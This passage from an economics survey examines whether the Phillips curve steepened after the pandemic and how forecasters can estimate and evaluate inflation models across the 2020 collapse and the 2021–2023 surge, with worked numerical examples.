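Their measure of tightness is crude because vacancy figures exist only for states, so they had to estimate the city figures from the state ones. Measurement error usually pulls an estimated slope towards zero, especially once time effects have removed the movements common to all cities. But the ordinary slope rose from 1.19 to 1.61 when they added time effects, so it is less likely that measurement error alone explains why the bend disappeared.

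A relationship that is linear in the logarithm of V/U is still curved in unemployment. In the earlier example, where the vacancy rate times the unemployment rate is always 16, a fall in unemployment from 8 to 7 per cent raises the logarithm of V/U by 0.27, and a fall from 4 to 3 per cent raises it by 0.58. With a constant slope of 1.61, the first fall adds 0.4 points to inflation and the second adds 0.9. The absence of an extra bend at V/U = 1 is therefore compatible with the pre-pandemic city studies, which found a steeper slope at low unemployment, but it contradicts a curve that is almost flat up to that threshold and very steep beyond it.

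City comparisons miss effects that operate only at the national level. If a retailer sets one price for the whole country and raises it because labour is scarce nationally, inflation rises in every city and the time effects absorb the increase. Beaudry and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, so they also tested national data.

### A slope that goes from −0.08 to −0.65

Jiang (2025), in *The Bones and Shapes of the Phillips Curve*, used data on metropolitan areas from 2001 to 2024 to test whether the slope had changed after 2019. He measured slack as unemployed people per vacancy, relative to the average area in the same quarter. Like Hazell and colleagues, he isolated the changes in slack that came from national demand for local industries. His main estimates of the structural slope, κ, are −0.08 before the pandemic and −0.65 from 2020 on, which makes the later curve about eight times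 as steep.

Most of the increase comes from converting ψ to κ. The regression estimates ψ, which also includes the effect of slack expected in later quarters. Jiang calculates κ with the formula from the state study, κ = ψ·(1 − δρ), where ρ is again the persistence of slack.

| | 2001–2019 | 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Full response, ψ | −0.71 | −1.04 |
| Persistence of slack, ρ (implied) | 0.89 | 0.38 |
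| Structural slope, κ | −0.08 | −0.65 |
| κ if persistence had stayed at 0.89 | −0.08 | −0.11 |

The conversion assumes that from 2020 on people expected 62 per cent of local slack to disappear within a quarter. That assumption fits the rebound in the summer of 2020 better than the labour shortage of 2022. If the expected persistence of slack had not changed, κ would have risen by less than half.

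The estimated change in ψ is −0.33 with a standard error of 0.74, so the 95 per cent interval runs from −1.8 to 1.1 and includes a much steeper curve, no change and a flatter curve. When Jiang tested for a change at V/U = 1 instead of in 2020, the extra slope was −0.25 with a standard error of 0.59. These estimates are too imprecise to show whether the curve became steeper or shifted.

The estimates are imprecise partly because the surge affected all areas together. The standard deviation of relative slack fell from 0.74 before the pandemic to 0.34 afterwards. Leverage depends on the square of an observation's distance from the mean, so a typical observation from 2020 on has only about a fifth of the weight of an earlier one. Time effects remove the national shock from the estimate, but they also remove most of the unusual tightness that made the period interesting.

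In Jiang's plots for 2020–2024, the simple relationship between slack and inflation has a slope of +0.36 without time effects, which would mean that slack raises inflation, and −0.70 with them. Omitting time effects produces the wrong sign here and a bend in the other study, so regional estimates that leave them out deserve little trust for this period.

### A curve that was steep in costs all along

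A third group of economists questions whether the curve was ever flat. In *Anatomy of the Phillips Curve*, Gagliardone, Gertler and colleagues (2025) related inflation to firms' marginal costs instead of slack and found a high slope. A Liberty Street Economics post, a companion to the one on large cost shocks, describes the curve as "alive and steep" on this measure.

They reconcile this with the usual flat estimates by splitting the slope in two:

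slope on output = (effect of costs on inflation) × (effect of output on costs)

In their estimates the first factor is large. The second is small, at least when inflation is moderate, as it was before the pandemic. For example, if a 1 per cent rise in costs adds 0.3 percentage points to inflation, but a 1 per cent rise in output raises costs by only 0.1 per cent, the slope on output is 0.03.

Costs can also rise for reasons other than output. In the example, a jump in energy prices that raises costs by 10 per cent adds 3 percentage points to inflation with output unchanged. On a plot of inflation against output or unemployment, this appears as an upward shift of the curve. Inflation can therefore surge if it responds strongly to costs, even if it responds weakly to slack, and a bend in the curve is not needed to explain the surge unless costs rise very fast.

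The cost-based curve gives forecasters a different problem, because they must forecast marginal costs, which firms do not report directly and which depend heavily on energy and import prices.

### The euro area and other economies

Europe had the inflation surge without the same boom in demand, so it offers a partly separate test. Neri, Conflitti and Lin (2026), in *The awakening of inflation and the return of the Phillips curve*, estimated slopes for euro-area countries in successive periods. They used monthly inflation excluding energy, at an annual rate, and three statistical filters that estimate the natural rate as a smooth trend in unemployment. The table gives their simplest specification, in which the slope is normally negative.

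| Period | One-sided trend | Two-sided trend | Band-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2012 | −0.38 | −0.76 | −0.91 |
| 2013–2019 | 0.11 | −0.27 | −0.09 |
| 2020–2021 | −1.93 | −1.30 | −2.49 |
| 2022–2023 | −3.38 | −3.85 | −7.37 |
| 2024–mid-2025 | −1.18 | −0.94 | −0.07 |

All three measures show a much steeper curve in 2022–2023. But the unemployment gap for the euro area as a whole was close to zero in those years, and Neri and colleagues attribute a dominant role to supply shocks. When inflation rises sharply and differences in unemployment are small, the estimated slope will be steep whatever caused the inflation. The slopes range from −3.4 to −7.4 depending on the choice of trend, and adding past inflation and energy prices reduces them to between −1.8 and −4.0.

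These regressions have a separate intercept for each country but no time effects, so the common energy shock remains in the data. Neri and colleagues report that including expected inflation makes no difference to their time-series estimates. But they used a survey of professional forecasters, and in the US data the bend remains when expectations are measured that way.

The evidence on the mechanism is better. The share of prices that changed each month rose from 7.8 per cent before March 2022 to 11.9 per cent over the following year, and inflation responded more to unemployment where and when firms repriced more often. In the country data, with controls for energy and past inflation and the two-sided trend, the slope is −0.5 at average repricing and −0.9 when repricing is 4 percentage points higher. The corresponding slope for 2022–2023 is −2.1, so more frequent repricing seems to explain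 a limited part of the steepening. The same calculation on a single series for the whole euro area gives a slope of −7.8, so the estimates differ widely in size.

Neri and colleagues also find that, when energy inflation is high, an unexpected rise in interest rates lowers inflation more and raises unemployment less. This is evidence for a steeper curve, because an interest rate surprise works through demand and isn't itself a supply shock. But energy inflation was exceptionally high only around one episode.

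In *Non-linearities in the Phillips curve*, Kirikos (2026) derived what a Phillips curve implies for forecasts of core inflation and the output gap, then used quarterly euro-area data for 2000–2024 to test whether two forecasting models met those conditions. He rejected a linear model in favour of one that switches between two regimes. But he chose values for the slope in advance instead of estimating it, and his regimes differ in both average inflation and the average output gap. A temporary shift in the curve could also produce a high-inflation regime, and Kirikos reads the episode as mostly a supply problem.

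Canare (2026), in *A nuanced analysis of the post-pandemic steepening of the Phillips Curve*, finds that the curve steepened on average across 56 economies after the pandemic, with either unemployment or output as the measure of slack. The steepening was stronger where inflation had risen more, where the unemployment gap had fallen or barely grown, and where trade had declined or barely increased relative to the economy. The first two patterns are consistent with either a steeper curve or a shifted one. A country where a supply shock hit hard during a strong recovery would have high inflation and low unemployment, and its estimated curve would steepen even if its true slope was constant. The link with trade is more informative, because weaker import competition could plausibly change the true slope. Smith and colleagues attributed the flattening around 2001 to the opposite change.

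### Slopes after 2023

If the curve steepened only because inflation was high or costs were rising fast, it should have flattened once the surge ended. The euro-area estimates partly support this. Every slope for 2024 to mid-2025 is much smaller than in 2022–2023, and in some specifications the slope is not statistically different from zero. The share of prices changed each month also returned to about 8.6 per cent after April 2023. On two of the three measures, however, the curve was still steeper than in 2013–2019. The latest period covers only 18 months, so it is too early to say whether that difference will last.

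Whether the US Phillips curve is still steep depends on what is supposed to have steepened it. Peneva and colleagues cite a tool that compares the whole distribution of price changes with that of earlier years. Since May 2023 the distribution has mostly resembled that of 1995–2020, which suggests that firms' pricing behaviour has returned to normal. But V/U was still 1.2 in June 2024, so on Benigno and Eggertsson's account the economy was still on the steep part of the curve, where a new demand boom or supply shock would have had a large effect on inflation. *Nonlinearities in the Phillips Curve in the Post-Pandemic Era* reports a stronger bend in data since 2019, but those data combine the surge with its aftermath, so the estimate cannot be used to tell whether the bend has weakened.

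### One episode behind most of the estimates

Peneva and colleagues warn that researchers are trying to explain a single outlier, and that any factor they add will probably seem more important than it was unless they account for the others. The staff think the curve mainly shifted up but also steepened somewhat, and that the speed of the recovery added some pressure. They do not think anyone can yet say how much each contributed.

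The threshold model is especially prone to this problem. Although the sample starts in 1988, the slope above the threshold is estimated largely from the surge, because most observations with V/U above 1 date from after 2020 and the most extreme ones have the greatest weight. In a simple version of the equation, a quarter's weight in estimating the extra slope is proportional to the squared logarithm of V/U. A quarter with a ratio of 2, as in early 2022, therefore has about 14 times the weight of one with a ratio of 1.2.

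Some models of a shift have the same weakness. Bernanke and Blanchard attribute most of the early surge to commodity prices and shortages in particular sectors, and they measure shortages by how often people searched for the word on Google. Peneva and colleagues note that this series varies meaningfully only during the pandemic. Its coefficient is therefore also estimated from one episode, and a forecaster using the model would have to predict the searches.

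Earlier decades help a little. Beaudry and colleagues found that controlling for household expectations removed the bend in most periods since 1960, but not in 1960–1969, when the labour market was also very tight. They argue that their equation does not suit that decade because long-run expectations were not anchored, but it is still a second case in which a bend remains after this control. The other inflation surges with V/U above 1 in Benigno and Eggertsson's history came during the two world wars and the Korean War, when demand and supply were again both far from normal. The pre-pandemic city studies provide cleaner evidence, but the bend they found was too small to produce inflation close to that of 2021–2022.

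A curve fitted to the surge could forecast too much inflation or too little. Suppose V/U rises from 1 to 1.5 with no supply shock and no change in expectations. The national equation with Cleveland Fed expectations predicts that inflation will rise by 1.7 points, while the one with household expectations predicts a rise of 0.3 points. If instead a large supply shock arrives when V/U is below 1, the first equation implies that core inflation will hardly move. Beaudry and colleagues fear that a central bank relying on that equation would wait too long to act, while household expectations rose and kept inflation high.

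The oil shock of 2026 could help distinguish between the two explanations. If core inflation rises strongly along with household expectations while V/U is below 1, that will count against the threshold model. If V/U is above 1, the new data will be as ambiguous as the existing data.

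## Estimating a model through a crisis

A forecaster who refits a model in late 2026 has both the 2020 collapse in activity and the 2021–2023 surge in inflation in the data, and has to decide how much weight to give each. Econometricians devised many of the available methods in 2020 and 2021 to stop the collapse from distorting their estimates. These methods give less weight to months with extreme values, which works well for the spring of 2020 but is more doubtful for 2021–2023, when the extreme values were the inflation that a forecaster most needs to understand.

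### Leaving months out

The simplest remedy is to drop the worst months from the estimation sample. Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, used a VAR with eleven monthly and quarterly US series starting in 1964 and published its forecasts every month from April 2020 to August 2021. They estimated the coefficients only on data up to January 2020. For later work, they recommend dropping March to June 2020 and keeping the later data.

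Their method assumes that the pandemic was a very large shock to an economy that otherwise worked as before. If the pandemic had changed how the economy works, the newest data would have been the most useful, and older data would have deserved less weight.

Deleting the crisis months from the estimation sample keeps them from distorting the coefficients, but a forecast made during the crisis still starts from a crisis reading. In a model with one lag and no intercept, the forecast h months ahead is ρ^h·y(T), where y(T) is the latest reading. If unemployment is 10 points above normal and ρ is 0.95, the model predicts a gap of 5.4 points a year later, even if the estimate of ρ is accurate. Schorfheide and Song's model had a similar problem in May 2020, when it predicted that GDP would stay 15 to 20 per cent below its pre-pandemic level until the end of 2021 and that unemployment would stay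 above 13 per cent. By the summer of 2021, GDP had recovered and unemployment was below 6 per cent. Including the crisis months in the estimation would have made the forecast even worse, putting GDP at the end of 2020 more than 40 per cent below its pre-pandemic level instead of about 20 per cent.

From July 2020 the model was about as accurate as the median professional forecaster. But in late 2020 both forecast inflation of around 2 per cent throughout 2021. The model's sample included the whole of the 1970s, and the pandemic had not distorted its coefficients, so these two conditions together were not enough to predict the surge.

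### Scaling up the errors

Lenza and Primiceri keep the crisis months but allow for larger errors in them. With one lag, their model is

y(t) = C + B·y(t−1) + s(t)·e(t)

The factor s(t) is 1 until February 2020. March, April and May 2020 each have their own factor, the 17, 70 and 20 reported earlier. After that the factor shrinks back towards 1. If S is the factor for May, the factor k months later is

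s = 1 + (S − 1)·ρ^k

Dividing the equation by s(t) gives an ordinary regression with errors of constant variance, in which each month has a weight of 1/s(t)². April 2020 then counts for 1/4,900 of a normal month. The estimated responses are therefore almost the same as if Lenza and Primiceri had deleted the three months.

Dropping the pandemic data and scaling the shocks lead to different estimates of forecast uncertainty. A model estimated without the pandemic data implies future shocks of the old size, so its forecast intervals are too narrow. In their 2020 working paper, Lenza and Primiceri wrote that dropping the data "vastly underestimates uncertainty". The journal version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (Lenza and Primiceri, 2022), says only that it "may" do so. The softer wording seems right. When Schorfheide and Song tried the scaling method on their own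 model, the central forecasts were similar to theirs, but the intervals were far too wide because the estimated scaling factor shrank slowly.

The speed of decay also affects how much a model can learn from the surge. Lenza and Primiceri's first data set ended in May 2020, so they had to assume a rate, and they centred it on 20 per cent a month. The same factor multiplies the errors in every equation, including those for prices. Starting from a factor of 20 in May 2020, the later months have the following weights:

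| Month | Weight if the factor decays by 20% a month | Weight if it decays by 10% a month |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| May 2021 | 19% | 2.5% |
| December 2021 | 62% | 8% |
| June 2022 | 87% | 18% |

With the slower decay, the model would give little weight to the first year and a half of the surge because employment and spending had been volatile in 2020. Cascaldi-Garcia criticizes the assumption that one factor and one rate of decay fit every series. His own method gives each pandemic month a separate intercept, and a tuning setting controls how much of that month's information the intercept absorbs. The setting that worked best removed most, but not all, of the pandemic signal.

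### Changing volatility and one-off outliers

The methods above require the modeller to say when the crisis happened. Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility*, let the data find the unusual months. Leaving aside the links between series, the error in each equation is

v(t) = σ(t)·o(t)·q(t)·ε(t)

where ε is an ordinary normally distributed shock. The other three terms set its size:

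- σ(t) is stochastic volatility, as in Stock and Watson's trend model, so the model expects any change in it to last.
- o(t) is a one-off outlier. It equals 1 in most months, but with a small probability p it takes a value between 2 and 20, for that month only.
- q(t) produces fat-tailed errors, meaning frequent but milder outliers.

If a model allows only permanent changes in volatility, a single extreme month can keep its volatility forecasts too high afterwards. In April 2020, a model with only the permanent component, σ, put the typical error for US payroll growth near 60, up from less than 10 at the start of the year, and forecast no decline. The full model, which also allows temporary changes, put it near 90 but treated nearly all of the increase as temporary, and its permanent component peaked at about 12.

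Carriero and colleagues used 16 monthly US series starting in 1959. With data to April 2020, their constant-variance model forecast that payrolls would shrink at an annual rate of 136 per cent in May. The forecast was −17.8 per cent with stochastic volatility alone and −20.1 per cent in the full model. Payrolls grew in May, so all three forecasts had the wrong sign, but the last two were at least plausible. Those two differed mainly in the width of their intervals.

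The benefit of the outlier term depends on the period. A version with stochastic volatility and large outliers, but without fat tails, fitted the data best in 1975–1984, 2008–2014 and the first year of the pandemic, although its advantage during the pandemic came almost entirely from March to June 2020. Plain stochastic volatility fitted best in 1985–2007. Carriero and colleagues also tried treating extreme values as missing. This gave narrow forecast intervals but a very poor fit in the pandemic, because such a model does not allow for new outliers.

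They then compared the full model with plain stochastic volatility in forecasts from 1975 to 2017. The central forecasts were about equally accurate. On a measure that also scores the forecast intervals, the full model did better by 2 to 6 per cent one year ahead and by as much as 15 per cent two years ahead. The gain was largest for real income. They also mention gains for consumption, industrial production, employment, hours and share prices, but not for inflation. They flag values more than five times the interquartile range from the median as large outliers, and by this rule inflation had them only before the pandemic. Their data end in March 2021, just before inflation surged.

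### Fat-tailed errors

Some modellers use fat-tailed errors alone. The usual choice is Student's t distribution, whose parameter d sets how common large errors are. A small d means fat tails, and a large d brings the distribution close to normal. If z is a quarter's miss divided by the typical size of the errors, the quarter's weight in the estimate is proportional to

(d + 1) / (d + z²)

| Size of the miss, z | Weight when d = 3 | Weight when d = 30 |
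|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 57% | 91% |
| 4 | 21% | 67% |
| 10 | 4% | 24% |

A quarter's weight depends only on the size of its miss, not on how extreme slack was. Fat tails therefore did not stop the slope of Bobeica and Hartwig's simplified Phillips curve from falling in 2020, when slack was extreme but inflation was not. In a euro-area VAR, however, they did find some benefit from fat tails, as Carriero and colleagues note. A VAR also has an equation for output, where the misses of 2020 were very large. In the surge the misses in inflation were large too, so the method gives those quarters less weight, as intended. When d is 3, eight quarters that each miss by four times the usual amount together count for only as much as 1.7 ordinary quarters.

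Discounting the surge this heavily is hard to justify, because the misses do not look independent. They had the same sign for a long run of quarters, which suggests that the equation lacked a variable or had a wrong coefficient. A t distribution cannot capture that, because it treats each quarter's error as a separate draw.

Ertl and colleagues found that VARs with t-distributed errors or stochastic volatility forecast inflation better than a range of other models in the euro-area countries most exposed to Russian energy. A plausible reason is that giving less weight to the most extreme months kept the estimated persistence of inflation from rising so high that the forecasts became explosive. Modest down-weighting can therefore improve forecasts even when the affected months contain real information.

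### Why the surge needs different treatment

Dropping the spring of 2020 does little harm, because it removes only four months from a sample of several hundred and those months contain little information about ordinary recessions. Stock and Watson (2025), in *Recovering from COVID*, attribute the unusual features of US economic activity in the pandemic, such as the shift in spending from services to goods, to a single unobserved shock that tracks COVID deaths closely and fades as the recovery proceeds. A forecaster who does not expect another pandemic can treat that shock as a separate event.

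The 2021–2023 surge lasted much longer, and the mechanisms economists propose for it, such as labour shortages, frequent repricing and rising household expectations, could all return without a pandemic. For a model fitted to data since the mid-1980s, dropping those years would remove most of the evidence on how prices behave when inflation is high. Forecasts of the next surge would then rely on the same flat Phillips curve and steady trend that failed in 2021.

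Keeping the surge at full weight also has a drawback, because the estimated Phillips curve slope then depends on how well the modeller has measured the supply shocks. A sensible compromise is to treat the two crises separately in the same model, with outlier terms for employment and output in 2020 and explicit measures of energy prices, shortages and household expectations for 2021–2023. Fitting the model with and without the surge then shows how much the forecast depends on it. If the two forecasts differ by a percentage point or more, reporting a single number overstates how much the forecaster knows.

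### Choosing a window after a break

Suppose the slope did change in 2021. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2007) shows that estimating the new slope with some older data can give a better forecast than using later data alone. The older data bias the estimate towards the old slope, but they also make it less noisy.

In the regression through the origin, let n be the sum of squared gaps since the break and m the sum from the older quarters that the modeller keeps. If every gap is 1, these are simply numbers of quarters. Let d now be the change in the slope and σ the typical error. The expected squared error of the estimated slope is

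[m/(m + n)]²·d² + σ²/(m + n)

The first part is the squared bias and the second is the noise. Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives the best amount of old data:

m = nσ² / (2nd² − σ²)

If 2nd² is no larger than σ², adding old data always helps, and the modeller should keep all of it.

In an example with eight quarters since the break, each with a gap of 1 and errors of 1 point, the slope starts at 0.2. If it rose to 1.2, m is about 0.5, so the modeller should keep almost no old data. If it rose to 0.6, the best choice is to keep about five old quarters. If it rose to 0.45, the modeller should ignore the break and keep all the old data, even though the slope more than doubled. With a hundred old quarters, the expected squared error is then 0.063, against 0.125 for the eight new quarters alone.

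The calculation assumes that the modeller knows the date and size of the break and that the new slope will last. Pesaran and Timmermann also considered averaging forecasts from several estimation windows when the break date is uncertain. The assumption that the new slope will last is harder to defend, because estimates for the euro area suggest the curve steepened and then flattened again.

A rolling window avoids having to date a break, but it drops old observations by an arbitrary rule. The twelve quarters of 2021–2023 make up 30 per cent of a ten-year window ending in late 2026. The last of them will leave the window at the end of 2033, when the estimated slope may drop as it did in the earlier rolling-window example.

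### Why tests disagree about breaks

Agyekum (2026), in *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve*, applied two methods to Canadian inflation from January 2012 to April 2026. One dated breaks to February 2021 and January 2024, while the other found none.

The first method, called PELT, divides the series into segments so as to minimize

total misfit within the segments + penalty × number of breaks

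The method works on the inflation rate itself. When inflation moves from around 2 per cent to much higher rates and stays there for many months, adding a separate segment reduces the misfit by more than the penalty for adding it. For a brief spike, the reduction may be smaller than the penalty. For unemployment, which jumped to 14.3 per cent in 2020, the method found breaks in May 2017 and January 2024 but none in 2020.

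The second method, the CUSUM test, adds up the forecast errors of an autoregression with one lag and checks whether the running total moves too far from zero. The model bases each forecast on last month's inflation. If inflation climbs from 1 to 8 per cent over 16 months and the model projects the latest rate, it misses by only about 0.4 percentage points on average. When inflation falls, the errors change sign and bring the total back towards zero. Agyekum gives a similar explanation, that the test has little power against short-lived spikes.

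Both results can be correct. The average level of inflation changed for a time, while the link between one month's inflation and the next may have stayed much the same. A forecaster who relies on a fixed average needs to know about the change in level, but it matters less for a one-month-ahead forecast from an autoregression.

A forecaster in early 2021 could not have detected the break with either method. Agyekum dates it to February 2021 using data that run to 2026, and the break is visible only because of what happened afterwards.

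### Drifting parameters and regime switching

Some models let the parameters change without a break date. In a drifting-parameter model the slope follows a random walk, and each new quarter moves it by

change in slope = x·P·(miss) / (x²·P + σ²)

where x is tightness, P is the variance that expresses the model's uncertainty about the slope, and σ is the typical error. Suppose x is 1, the uncertainty about the slope is 0.1 (so P is 0.01), and inflation comes in 2 points above the forecast. If σ is 0.5, the slope rises by 0.08. If the model also has stochastic volatility and raises σ to 2 in response to the same miss, the slope rises by only 0.005. The more readily a model treats a surge as noise, the less it learns from it.

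Drift can also go the wrong way, as it did in Stevanović's time-varying model in 2020.

A regime-switching model instead jumps between fixed sets of parameters. Each quarter it updates the odds that the economy is in the crisis regime:

new odds = old odds × (likelihood of this inflation rate in a crisis / its likelihood in calm times)

Take a calm regime in which inflation averages 2 per cent with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a crisis regime with an average of 7 per cent and a standard deviation of 3 points. Each quarter the chance of entering a crisis is 1 per cent and the chance of leaving one is 10 per cent. Starting from a quarter that was certainly calm, the model reacts as follows:

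| Quarter | Inflation | Probability of the crisis regime | Forecast for the next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 5% | 36% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 6% | 99.8% | 6.5% |
| 4 | 7% | nearly 100% | 6.5% |
| 5 | 4% | 93% | 6.2% |
| 6 | 2% | 30% | 3.4% |

The model takes three quarters to detect the surge, even though it has an exact description of a crisis built in. It is also late to detect the decline. Because of these delays, an inflation rate of 4 per cent leads to a forecast of 2.1 per cent before the peak and 6.2 per cent after it.

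A modeller can speed up the first reaction by raising the chance of entering a crisis from 1 to 10 per cent. The forecast after the first quarter rises from 2.1 to 3.1 per cent. But in calm times, with inflation at 2 per cent, the model forecasts about 2.5 per cent every quarter. Reacting slowly protects against false alarms, so a model that uses only past inflation cannot avoid both problems.

In practice, switching models must also estimate the crisis regime from a handful of episodes. If the next inflation surge has a different cause or speed, the model may switch to parameters that fit the 1970s or 2022 but not the new one.

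### Aggregate and sectoral inflation

Watson (2026), in *Forecasting the Covid Surge in Inflation*, asks whether models with stochastic volatility and changing persistence would have forecast the surge better than forecasters and policymakers did. The models used only the current and past inflation data available at the time. Models that used inflation in separate sectors forecast the surge better than forecasters and policymakers did, while those that used a single inflation series did no better.

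The trend model described at the start helps explain the first result. After a calm period such as 1984–2004, it puts about 35 per cent of its weight on the latest quarter. If inflation jumps from 2 to 6 per cent and stays there, the estimated trend is 3.4 per cent after one quarter, 4.3 after two and 5.3 after four. Stochastic volatility can raise that weight, but only after a run of large changes.

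An outlier term weakens the first reaction further. If the model treats the first quarter as an outlier, with a temporary shock five times the usual size, the weight on that quarter falls to about 2 per cent and the estimated trend stays at 2.1. If inflation remains high, the model soon stops treating the quarter as an outlier, because two outliers in a row are very unlikely. If outliers come once in ten years, a consecutive pair should occur by chance only about once in 400 years. But the outlier term will still have delayed the trend estimate's response by a quarter or two.

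Sectoral data can shorten the wait. A 2-point rise in total inflation may come from a 20-point jump in a sector with a tenth of spending, or from a 2-point rise in every sector. A model of total inflation cannot tell them apart. Esady and Mate (2025), in *Monthly Trend Inflation Measurement at Sectoral Level*, use a model that can. Apart from seasonal patterns and temporary shocks, inflation in sector i is

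π(i, t) = a(i)·c(t) + τ(i, t)

where c is a trend common to all sectors, a(i) is the sector's sensitivity to it, and τ(i) is the sector's own trend. Adding up the sectors by their share of spending gives the trend in total inflation.

Esady and Mate used data on 31 sectors of the UK consumer price index from 2000 to 2023 and found that the sectoral model estimated the overall trend about 50 per cent more precisely than the single-series version. They trace the recent rise in the trend mostly to economy-wide shocks to goods prices, with some shocks specific to particular services. A more precise trend estimate does not by itself prove that the model forecasts better, but Watson's comparison provides evidence of better forecasts for the United States.

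Sectoral data probably helped more in late 2021 than early in the surge. In July 2021 vehicles and travel still accounted for most of the recent acceleration in US prices, so a sectoral model would have given forecasters good reason to expect it to be temporary. Price increases spread to more sectors later, and a model that tracked this spread then had an advantage.

Watson's result also suggests that breaking the surge down by sector is better than deleting it. Three years of quarterly data give 12 observations of total inflation but 360 across 30 sectors. The sector observations are far from independent, because the sectors share the same shocks, but differences between sectors still help separate a lasting trend from a temporary disturbance.

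### Refitted models in 2024–2026

The most useful test now would compare forecasts for 2024–2026 from the same model estimated with and without the surge data. The period includes the end of the disinflation, the US tariffs of 2025 and the oil shock of 2026. Nobody appears to have published this comparison. The existing evidence is indirect and does not settle whether including the surge improved the models or made them predict too much inflation.

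Agyekum comes closest. He refitted most of his models every month through April 2026, so the later forecasts drew on the surge. The typical error of forecasts one month ahead, in percentage points, was lower for all of them after June 2023. Four of them show the pattern:

| Model | January 2021–June 2023 | July 2023–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA (an autoregression with past errors added) | 0.58 | 0.36 |
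| VAR with unemployment | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Random forest | 1.48 | 0.49 |
| Boosted trees | 1.18 | 0.53 |

Inflation was easier to forecast after the surge, so some improvement was likely. The random forest improved most, from 2.5 times the ARIMA model's error to 1.4 times. This may be because its sample now included months of high inflation, or because a forest's forecasts stay near past averages, which helps when inflation returns to normal. The two explanations are hard to separate without a forest fitted to a sample that omits the surge.

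Agyekum's results for longer horizons look more impressive but deserve caution. One year ahead, the random forest's typical error over the whole test was 1.07 points, compared with 3.32 for the ARIMA model. The forest's error one month ahead was slightly larger, at 1.12 points. Forecasts rarely become more accurate as the horizon lengthens, especially when inflation rises above 8 per cent and falls back. The one-year test covers fewer months, which may explain part of the improvement, but the training sample may also have included later data.

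Ciccarelli and Kornprobst (2026), in *Still fit for purpose?*, report that the European Central Bank's earlier models underestimated the inflation surge even when staff fed in the actual commodity prices, interest rates and exchange rates. They attribute this to parameters estimated largely on years of low inflation and to linear equations that could not capture large shocks. The bank has since re-estimated its main models on longer samples and now checks them against models in which the response to shocks depends on the state of the economy.

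A 10 per cent rise in energy and food prices raises core prices by 0.09 per cent in the linear version, and by between 0.12 and 0.22 per cent in the nonlinear version, depending on inflation and the labour market. For the March 2026 scenarios, staff adjusted the responses in the main models according to the severity of the energy shock. Ciccarelli and Kornprobst do not report forecast errors for the revised models, so the evidence for the changes is still how well they explain the surge.

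Refitted models may predict too much inflation. Montes-Galdón's neural network, which learned from the 2021 data, did worse than professional forecasters once inflation was falling. In 2025 the ECB's Isabel Schnabel also described the steepening of the Phillips curve after the pandemic as temporary and saw signs that it was flattening again, according to the Debrecen Sun's *Isabel Schnabel (ECB) at Stanford*. If so, a model that kept the steep slope would overstate how much inflation responds to any tightening or loosening of the labour market.

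Inflation since then gives no clear evidence either way. Dynan and Wilcox (January 2026) noted in *The COVID Era Inflation Surge* that inflation was back at target in the euro area but still above it in many other countries. A model with an upward bias would therefore have done badly in the euro area and better elsewhere. In the United States, where inflation was 3.8 per cent in October 2026, the same bias would have reduced the model's errors even if its slope was wrong.

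A fair comparison would therefore have to separate the shocks from the responses to them. No model could have predicted the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, whatever its estimation sample. The US import price index excludes duties, so a Phillips curve that uses it to measure supply shocks misses the direct effect of the tariffs, whatever its coefficients. Rerunning both copies of the model with the actual oil prices and tariff rates would show whether the surge had improved the estimated responses. Even then, the difference may be hard to detect. For a 10 per cent rise in energy and food prices, the ECB's linear and nonlinear versions differ by at most 0.13 points in their estimates for core prices, much less than an ordinary forecast error.

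## Evaluating forecasts when the test period contains a crisis

Suppose that two models have forecast inflation for 100 calm quarters and 8 crisis quarters. Model A misses by 0.5 percentage points in every calm quarter and by 4 points in every crisis quarter. Model B misses by 0.6 and 3 points. Their mean squared forecast errors are

A: (100 × 0.5² + 8 × 4²) / 108 = 1.42

B: (100 × 0.6² + 8 × 3²) / 108 = 1.00

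Model B wins easily, although A was closer in 100 of the 108 quarters.

Ranking B above A is right for a user whose losses grow with the square of the forecast error and who expects crises to recur, even rarely. A's squared error is 0.11 lower than B's in a calm quarter and 7 higher in a crisis quarter, so B stays ahead as long as more than 1.5 per cent of quarters are crisis quarters, or about two years in 130. The choice of squared errors matters more than the frequency of crises, because it gives a 4-point error 64 times the weight of a half-point error. If losses grow in proportion to the error instead, A is slightly better, with a mean absolute error of 0.76 against 0.78 for B.

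The verdict does not prove that B is better at predicting crises, because squaring the errors hides their direction. Suppose A was always too low, while B was 0.6 points too high in calm quarters and 3 points too low in the crisis. B's forecasts were then about a point above A's in every quarter, so B did not respond to the crisis any more than A did. If B was instead too low in the calm quarters as well, its forecasts rose by 1.1 points relative to A's when the crisis came, which is better evidence of skill. Even then, the eight quarters may all belong to one episode, and the next crisis may be different.

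### The Diebold–Mariano test

The standard way to check whether a difference in accuracy could be due to chance is a test that Diebold and Mariano proposed in 1995. Let d(t) be A's squared error minus B's in quarter t, so that a positive value favours B. The test statistic is

DM = √T · (mean of d) / s

where T is the number of quarters and s² is the long-run variance of d. A common estimate of it is

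s² = c(0) + 2·Σ [(M − l)/M]·c(l), summed over l from 1 to M − 1

Here c(l) is the covariance between d and its value l quarters earlier, and M sets how many lags to include. In a large sample, a statistic beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

In the example the mean of d is 0.42. If the eight crisis quarters are consecutive, the result depends on M:

| Lags included | DM statistic |
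|---|---|
| None (M = 1) | 2.3 |
| One (M = 2) | 1.7 |
| Seven (M = 8) | 1.0 |

In the first row, the crisis counts as eight independent pieces of evidence for B. In the last row it counts as little more than one, which is closer to the truth, and the test then cannot distinguish between the models.

A more severe crisis does not make a difference in forecast accuracy easier to detect. Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024), in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, prove that a single huge loss difference drives the t-statistic for equal predictive ability towards 1 or −1. If one of T quarters has a positive loss difference D and the rest are negligible, the mean is D/T and the standard deviation is about D/√T. The statistic is then about √T·(D/T)/(D/√T) = 1, however large D is.

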